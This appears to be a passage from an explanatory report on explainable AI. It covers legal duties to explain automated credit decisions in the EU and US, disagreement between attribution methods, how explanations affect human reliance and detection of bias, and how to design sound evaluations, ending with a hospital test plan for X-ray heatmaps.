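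## Legal records: explanations owed to people and regulators

A person refused a loan can't run experiments on the bank's model, so she has to rely on what the bank tells her. In many places, the law sets a minimum for what the bank must tell her. Other rules cover what developers must tell the businesses that use their systems, and how banks should check their own models.

| Rule | Who must do what | Status in December 2026 |
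|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | Companies must explain automated decisions to affected people who ask | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Developers must make outputs interpretable for the businesses that use their systems | Applies to credit scoring from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Developers must design systems so that people can oversee and override them | Applies to credit scoring from December 2027 |
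| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Businesses that use AI must explain certain decisions to affected people who ask | Applies since August 2026, at least on paper |
| Regulation B (US) | Lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons | In force |
| Model-risk guidance (US) | Large banks should test and challenge their models | Revised in April 2026, not enforceable |
| Colorado's AI law | Banks must disclose their use of AI and show the data behind a refusal | Takes effect in January 2027 |

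The GDPR is the EU's general privacy law, and the AI Act is its general law on AI. The three AI Act articles apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

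The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions a company makes solely by automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. A plausible account of some other procedure therefore doesn't satisfy that right. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it sent her, the agency has to explain the difference.

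The explanation must also be short and clear enough to use. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. It suggested that an Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This lets someone other than the company compare the explanation with the real calculation.

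These rules may still apply to a bank when an employee approves each refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

### A right with an uncertain start

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to supply instructions and design their systems so that a business can interpret the outputs. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article prescribes SHAP or any other explanation method. Many participants in the experiments described earlier could not have done what Article 14 expects, even with explanations.

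Both articles were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a person makes with an AI's help, so it reaches further than the GDPR. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define these don't apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly or public authorities use them. Read literally, this means a private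 lender who introduced a model in 2026 and left its design unchanged might never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation, though courts haven't yet settled the point.

### American refusal letters

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to lenders whether or not they use AI. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The lender must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

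The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This applies even if the applicant would not understand how a factor, such as the age of her car, relates to creditworthiness. Like the European court, the CFPB requires reasons to be faithful, whether or not they are plausible.

However, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. An American letter therefore resembles a feature attribution without the numbers, and may give the applicant little idea of what to change.

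The CFPB had also published guidance on AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) warned them not to pick a reason from the official sample form if it didn't match the real one. The agency withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it says that guidance should reduce compliance burdens and that it is cutting back its enforcement, and it calls the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

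The Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, so a lender who gives a false one is breaking the law, although the CFPB is now less likely to pursue the violation.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's law will instead require banks to show customers all the data an AI used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A customer can check her own data far more easily than a ranking of what influenced a model's decision.

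### At the compliance desk

Suppose the imaginary bank from the first section had to follow Regulation B. Its model estimates the German applicant's risk of default at 70%, far above the 25% threshold for refusal. Software ranks the inputs by how much they counted against the applicant, a compliance officer turns the top two into the reasons stated in the refusal letter, and a reviewer signs it.

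The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable ways to rank the inputs. The bank can compare the applicant with all applicants, or only with those who narrowly passed. For this bank's linear model, both methods are the SHAP calculation from the first section, with the averages taken over different groups.

Suppose that the model also takes off three points for each year in the current job, and that the German applicant's time in the job is average. Applicants who just passed asked for 42 months on average, had 1,500 DM in their accounts and had been in their jobs five years longer. Their credit histories were average.

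| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan length | +28 | +6 |
| Account balance | +16 | +28 |
| Time in current job | 0 | +15 |
| Credit history | −4 | −4 |
| Total | +40 | +45 |

The totals are correct in both columns, because the average risk is 30% among all applicants and 25% among those who just passed. The bank could lawfully send either letter, but one would give loan length and account balance as the reasons, and the other would give account balance and time in current job. An applicant who received the first might ask for a shorter loan, while one who received the second might save up and wait a few years.

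The compliance officer can then introduce an error of her own. The CFPB's sample form has a box for length of employment but none for checking account balance, so she has to write that reason in. If she is in a hurry, she might tick the box for insufficient income instead. Most readers would find that plausible, but this model doesn't use income.

The reviewer can catch this mistake by comparing the letter with the ranking. To check the ranking itself, she would need access to the model and the comparison group. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies, recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. The guidance mentions interpretability measures and comparison with other models as possible ways to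 assess a model's design.

The guidance replaces a 2011 version and is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, although they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of the law. The guidance excludes generative AI. If a bank had a language model write its refusal letters, the guidance wouldn't cover the model, but the letters would still have to comply with Regulation B.

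### Choosing between two rankings

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often attribution methods disagree and what data scientists do about it. One of their measures is the share of features that two methods' top-$k$ lists have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

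For the two letters, $k$ is 2 and only account balance appears in both lists, so the agreement is one half. The agreement is zero under a stricter measure that also requires a feature to have the same rank in both lists.

The researchers compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, on tables, text and images, and found that their explanations often conflicted. They also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants mostly used rules of thumb, such as choosing a method they knew or the explanation that better matched their intuition. Compliance staff who followed their intuition would favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. It is unclear whether they do this, since only 8.8% of the practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey mentioned regulatory compliance as a goal.

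Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Suppose the bank's model stopped adding risk after 36 months. A method that uses the slope of the model's output at 48 months would give loan length a score of zero, since a slightly shorter loan would not change the output. SHAP would still count the length against the applicant, because 48 months is riskier than the average loan.

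Later researchers have tried to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) trained models with a penalty for disagreement between two methods. Those methods then agreed more on new cases, as did some methods outside the penalty, but there was a trade-off between agreement and accuracy. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful, because Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems apply to SHAP even when another method gives the same scores.

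*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge et al., 2023) looks for statements that hold across all models that fit the data well, and leaves two features unranked when those models order them differently. This is a sensible precaution for a scientist who wants to learn about borrowers. A lender, however, has to explain the model it used to refuse the applicant, even if the reasons would have been different under an equally accurate model.

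A more practical safeguard is for the bank to choose the method and comparison group before it sees any applications. Staff then can't pick the more convenient reasons case by case, although the bank can still choose a method that suits it overall.

### Looking for discrimination

Some people hope that explanations will let a reviewer see when a model discriminates. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher or a professor, with help from an AI whose mistakes could follow gender stereotypes, such as classifying a female professor as a teacher. The explanations highlighted words associated with gender for some participants and words relevant to the job for others.

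When participants saw gendered words highlighted, they considered the AI less fair and overrode more of its stereotypical recommendations. When they saw job-related words highlighted, they tended to accept its stereotypical mistakes. Neither kind of highlighting helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They were reacting to how the explanation looked, but a biased model's explanation can look unbiased, and developers can deliberately make it look that way.

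A model can treat men and women differently without using gender directly. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) compared models that used a protected characteristic directly with models that used a proxy, meaning another feature correlated with it. Explanations helped people notice the direct bias but not the bias through a proxy. In both cases, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling people about the bias and the correlation helped with proxies, but someone has to discover both first.

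Professional experience may not stop reviewers from following discriminatory AI advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) found that 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI's advice about as often as advice from an AI programmed to be fair. The study tested human oversight and didn't isolate the effect of explanations, but the participants' task was close to that of a reviewer who signs off on loan decisions.

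Such a reviewer may also lack the information she needs. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the imaginary bank, and it approves 600 of the men and 450 of the women. Many of the refused women have changed jobs recently, perhaps after having children, and their letters correctly list time in current job as a reason. If the reviewer reads the letters one at a time, she will find nothing wrong with them. She will see the gap of 15 percentage points only if she counts approvals by gender. She would then have to find out whether time in a job predicts default as well for women as for men, and whether another model could predict default equally well with a smaller gap.

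The CFPB has stopped using this kind of comparison to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer rely on disparate impact, the use of statistics to identify practices that disadvantage a group, intentionally or not. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed.

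Intentional discrimination in lending remains illegal, and proxies are still a problem. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A denial letter that gives "time in current job" as a reason describes such a record accurately but doesn't show whether it is a proxy.

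### Contesting a decision or certifying a process

The Court of Justice defends the right to an explanation on the grounds that people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand. Wachter and colleagues had made a similar case for counterfactuals. CK's dispute gives this view some support. The agency's account was poor, but because it was on record, the Austrian court could see that it didn't match the refusal. A stated reason can also expose a simple mistake, such as a bankruptcy that belongs to someone else with the same name.

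Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue the opposite in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A lender and a refused applicant have conflicting interests, and the lender chooses the model, the explanation method and the comparison group. Post hoc explanations are ambiguous enough that these choices can change the stated reasons. On this view, the reviewer who signs certifies that the bank followed its procedure, but nobody has checked whether the decision was accurate or fair. The two letters illustrate this, since a conscientious reviewer could sign either.

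Contesting a decision is also slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and the Court of Justice didn't answer the resulting questions until February 2025. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for more than five years. Court records can't show how many others received a false explanation and gave up, or never suspected that it was false.

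Bordt and colleagues are therefore right about explanations that only the lender can check. The case for contestability is much stronger where an authority can demand the underlying calculation, as the Court of Justice now requires when a company claims a trade secret. The authority could also rerun a sample of refusals with the stated factors changed, to test the stated reasons without waiting for a complaint.

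At the imaginary bank, it could set each stated factor to the average of the comparison group the bank had used. The German applicant's risk would fall from 70% to 26% for the letter citing loan length and account balance, and to 27% for the letter citing account balance and time in the job. Both letters would count as accurate, although neither change would quite get the loan approved. If the compliance officer had blamed insufficient income, setting income to the group's average would leave the risk at 70%.

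## How the use of explanations should be evaluated

Rerunning a bank's model can show whether a refusal letter is accurate, but not whether anyone made a better decision after reading it. Testing whether decisions improved requires a study with people, or a good reason for leaving them out. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

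In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this the strongest evidence, and suggest using explanations written by another person as a baseline for comparison. These studies are slow and expensive, and a good result at one hospital may not hold at another. The studies may also leave it unclear which part of a system helped, as in the trial in Nairobi's clinics.

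Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task, often one that laypeople can do, such as predicting a model's output. Researchers can control such a task closely, but it may leave out whatever makes the real decision hard. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results from tasks where people predicted an AI's answers did not predict results from tasks where people made decisions with its help.

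In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers score an explanation without involving people, for example by counting the features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly for kinds of models that experiments with people have already validated. Few papers on explanations report a user study, so much of the field ignores this condition. A bad score also doesn't prove that an explanation is useless. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation-highlighting system would fail any test of faithfulness but still improve its users' decisions.

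### Who was right at first

Users' final accuracy only partly measures how an explanation affects their decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is right on 70 of 100 yes/no questions. Its users follow half of its answers at random and reverse the rest, so they get 50 right. One explanation leads them to follow only 30 answers, all of them right. Another leads them to follow 90, including all 30 wrong ones. Both explanations raise the users' score to 60, but only the first helps them catch the AI's mistakes.

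Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer each question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. They count only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. When the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. This gives two measures, which the paper calls relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Simpler names are the switch rate and the hold rate:

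$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{cases where she switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{cases where she was wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{hold rate} = \frac{\text{cases where she keeps her own answer}}{\text{cases where she was right and the AI wrong}}$$

Suppose doctors judge whether 100 X-rays show a disease, and never abandon an answer that the AI shares.

| Right at first | Cases | Right at the end, no explanations | Right at the end, with explanations |
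|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI | 24 | 12 | 20 |
| Only the doctor | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 81 |

With explanations, the doctors mostly become readier to give in to the AI. The switch rate rises from 50% to 83%, but the hold rate falls from 71% to 36%. When the doctors disagree with the AI, their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, measured by $d'$, hardly changes (0.57 without explanations and 0.60 with them). Judged by the total alone, the explanations seem to work, because 81 right answers is more than the doctors (70) or the AI (80) get alone and so counts as complementary performance.

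Giving in to the AI helps only while the AI is accurate enough. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the AI's accuracy falls to 60%. Of 100 cases, the doctor and the AI are now both right on 42, only the AI on 18, only the doctor on 28, and neither on 12. If the doctors switch to the AI's answer or keep their own at the same rates as before, the ranking reverses.

| Cases right out of 100 | AI 80% accurate | AI 60% accurate |
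|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70 | 70 |
| AI alone | 80 | 60 |
| Doctors with AI, no explanations | 78 | 71 |
| Doctors with AI and explanations | 81 | 67 |

With explanations, the doctors now do worse than they would without any AI. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the doctors', as in this example, the explanations help only when the AI is right more than about 71% of the time. Readers can make this calculation for their own AI only if an experiment reports both rates, rather than just "78 against 81".

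The rates may change with the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on a highly accurate AI and too little on a weaker one. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that an AI that analysed the case instead of recommending an answer was most useful when it performed poorly. The calculation is therefore a forecast, and a new experiment is needed if accuracy drops a lot.

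### The measures in real experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. With highlighted words as explanations, the switch rate rose from 29.6% to 38.9%. The hold rate went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that participants weren't simply following the AI more often, because the hold rate would then have fallen significantly.

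Without explanations, participants kept their own answer 71.9% of the time when the AI was wrong, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But these participants switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%), so they kept their answers because they rarely switched at all. Participants given explanations switched 31% of the time when the AI was wrong and 39% when it was right, so explanations may have made people slightly better at telling good advice from bad. Their final accuracy was still only 56%. The model was about 86% accurate, but the researchers had chosen reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

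*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports results that look more like the X-ray example. Explanations that included example cases raised the switch rate compared with feature attributions, and lowered the hold rate compared with no explanations. Both estimates were imprecise, and the fall in the hold rate could be anywhere from 1% to about 25%. Mishra and colleagues checked for this pattern in their car-price experiment. Adding written explanations raised the share of right decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that the explanations affected people's responses to right and wrong advice differently.

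Researchers also define overreliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the switch and hold rates. Another ten counted every case where a person's final answer matched a wrong AI answer, even if she had already given that answer before seeing the AI's. For the X-rays with the 80% AI, the second definition puts overreliance at 50% without explanations and 75% with them. Counting only the cases where the doctor was right before seeing the AI's answer gives 29% and 64%. Overreliance rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition.

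In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice. Calculating the switch and hold rates requires these first answers, but many people at work see the AI's output immediately. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that participants may stick to their first answers. Researchers can check for this by adding a group that sees the advice from the start and comparing its final accuracy with that of the other groups.

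### Six faults in experiments

Even with good measures, an experiment needs an AI-only group, which sees predictions without explanations. Without one, researchers may credit explanations with a benefit that comes mostly from the predictions, as it did in Haag's pooled experiments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment on meals, for example, had no such group.

The AI also has to be equally accurate in every group, which it wasn't in the radiology experiment with GPT-4. Showing every group the same predictions solves this problem.

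Experiments often test laypeople instead of experts, as did 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. About half of the papers acknowledged this as a limitation. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, written explanations worked best for laypeople but showed no such advantage among physicians, which a hospital would have had no reason to expect from the lay results alone.

Participants may also stop paying attention during a long experiment. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people read 50 short biographies and identify each person's occupation with an AI's help. Every block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong AI answer, so the researchers could track overreliance over time. Among people who completed all 50 in one session, overreliance trended up from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, and the time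 spent on each biography fell by more than half.

Other participants did the blocks at least an hour apart, but this didn't clearly reduce overreliance. Some of them complained about the number of sessions, so they may have been just as bored. People may also come to trust an AI more the longer they use it, which would be a problem at work too. Spreading the AI's errors evenly is worthwhile in either case because it reveals the trend.

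Questionnaires are a weak substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's stated reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether an explanation had helped, because a good explanation of a bad model should lower trust (Miller, 2022, *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*).

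Miller therefore recommends testing explanations on models that researchers know differ in quality. In one such design, participants learn about a better and a worse model from the models' explanations. They then choose which model should do each new task before seeing either model's answer, and they lose something if they choose badly. If the explanations work, participants will pick the better model more often.

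An explanation may change people's behaviour just by being there. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, heatmaps that highlighted random words had most of the effect of real ones. Without the random version, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the information in the heatmaps. Few researchers include such a placebo control. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) searched a large library of computing research and identified only four user studies that compared a working system with a sham one.

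*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with a placebo, which was an explanation taken from the wrong case. Two language models acted as readers and judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. Well-written explanations didn't make the readers more accurate on any of five tasks, but they did make them more confident, as did the placebo. When the researchers fed the forecasting model abnormal data, the explanations seemed to make readers less likely to notice that its forecasts were unreliable. People might react differently, so the experiment is more useful as a design to copy than as evidence about practitioners.

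A placebo explanation can also make decisions worse, for example if a doctor rejects the AI's correct diagnosis because the explanation is obviously about another patient. A real explanation could then lead to better decisions than the placebo without being any better than no explanation. Experiments with a placebo therefore still need a group that sees the AI's output without an explanation.

### Judging research by the decisions it enables

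Orgad and colleagues want to change what counts as success in interpretability research, which covers both explanations for users and studies of a model's internals. They call research actionable if its findings change the decisions people make in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They then ask how concrete the proposed action is and how well it has been tested. A statement that findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both.

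Evaluations should compare interpretability methods with simple alternatives. Orgad and colleagues criticize researchers for grading "on a curve" by comparing these methods only with one another. Someone who adjusts a model's internal features to make it refuse harmful requests should also try telling it to refuse in the prompt, or training it briefly on examples. In one benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, prompting and training often worked better. Similarly, the three most successful tools in AuditBench didn't use the target model's internals.

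An explanation given to a doctor or loan officer can be compared with simpler alternatives. One is a confidence score, which did as well as explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Another is a sentence stating how often the AI is right. This second comparison is important because the random-word heatmaps would pass a test based only on better decisions. If an explanation merely persuades people to follow an accurate AI, plainly stating the AI's accuracy might have the same effect more honestly.

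The proposal would require a large change. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues for research without a practical goal. It was a response to Google DeepMind's turn towards practical safety problems, but Orgad and colleagues treat it as an objection to their proposal too. Bau's example is Galileo, who made a telescope in 1609 and showed Venetian senators ships too far away to see by eye, for which they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks that AI offers a similar opportunity to learn what thinking is, and that researchers should take it even if nothing useful comes of it.

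Orgad and colleagues reply that they are not asking for all research to be immediately useful, only for the field to keep track of what its findings make possible. This removes much of the disagreement but not all of it, because if conferences start to reward actionable papers, researchers with open-ended questions will find it harder to publish, even if Orgad and colleagues did not intend that.

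Galileo's story also supports a middle position. The senators could check what they had seen through the telescope when the ships came into port, so people had reason to trust the telescope before anyone used it to look at Jupiter. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind post that Bau was answering, similarly allows researchers to follow their curiosity in exploratory projects, but says they should validate what they find on a task with a measurable result, such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

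A company that sells explanations to hospitals as a way to improve diagnosis still needs evidence that they improve diagnostic decisions.

### A test plan for one hospital tool

Suppose a hospital's emergency department has a tool that labels chest X-rays "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" and gives a confidence score. The vendor now offers heatmaps. The hospital could decide whether to turn them on as follows.

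1. **Define success.** The hospital writes down how bad a missed collapse is compared with a false alarm, say ten times as bad, and how large an improvement would justify the heatmaps. It does this before seeing any results.

2. **Find out how much there is to gain.** It collects old X-rays for which a later CT scan settled the answer. Emergency doctors read some of them without help, and the hospital counts how often both, one or neither of the doctor and the tool were right. If they almost never disagree, heatmaps can't change much. (Patients who had a CT scan may be unusual, so the hospital should also include some whose diagnosis became clear in other ways.) *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a way to separate losses from relying on the tool too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart.

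3. **Test the heatmaps without users.** Radiologists outline the collapsed area on some of the X-rays, and the hospital checks whether the heatmaps highlight it. If they highlight the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, the tool may be recognizing patients who already have a diagnosis. The hospital should then investigate the tool itself before going any further.

4. **Run an experiment on old cases.** The participants are the emergency doctors who will use the tool. They answer, see the tool's output and answer again. Each doctor reads some X-rays with the label and confidence score, and different ones with a heatmap added. The hospital randomly assigns the X-rays and the order, keeps sessions short and spreads the tool's errors evenly. A separate group sees placebo heatmaps from other patients' X-rays, because doctors who notice bad heatmaps may stop trusting good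 ones. The hospital compares the cost of the errors in each condition, the switch and hold rates, $d'$ and the time taken.

5. **Include enough of the tool's mistakes.** Detecting a fall in the hold rate from 70% to 60% takes about 350 cases per condition in which the doctor was right and the tool wrong, for an 80% chance of success. If this happens in 14% of cases, as in the earlier example, the hospital needs 2,500 readings per condition. Choosing X-rays so that the tool is wrong on half of them, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews, cuts this to about 1,000, or 25 doctors reading 40 X-rays each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because readings by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. The hospital then applies the measured rates to its normal mix of cases.

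6. **Try it on current patients.** Doctors may be warier of a tool that is wrong half the time, so the hospital has to confirm the forecast in ordinary use. For several months, it shows heatmaps for a randomly chosen half of patients and only the label and confidence score for the rest. Doctors work as they normally would, without recording a first answer. The hospital counts missed collapses, false alarms and the time until treatment. Missed collapses are rare, so it may have to pool its results with other hospitals'.

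7. **Keep checking the tool.** If the heatmaps help partly by making doctors follow the tool more often, the benefit depends on its accuracy. The hospital can use the switch and hold rates to calculate the accuracy below which heatmaps do more harm than good, giving missed collapses their extra weight. It then compares the tool's labels with confirmed diagnoses every month, and after any change to the software or the scanners. If accuracy falls below the limit, it turns the heatmaps off and checks whether doctors should still be using the tool at all.
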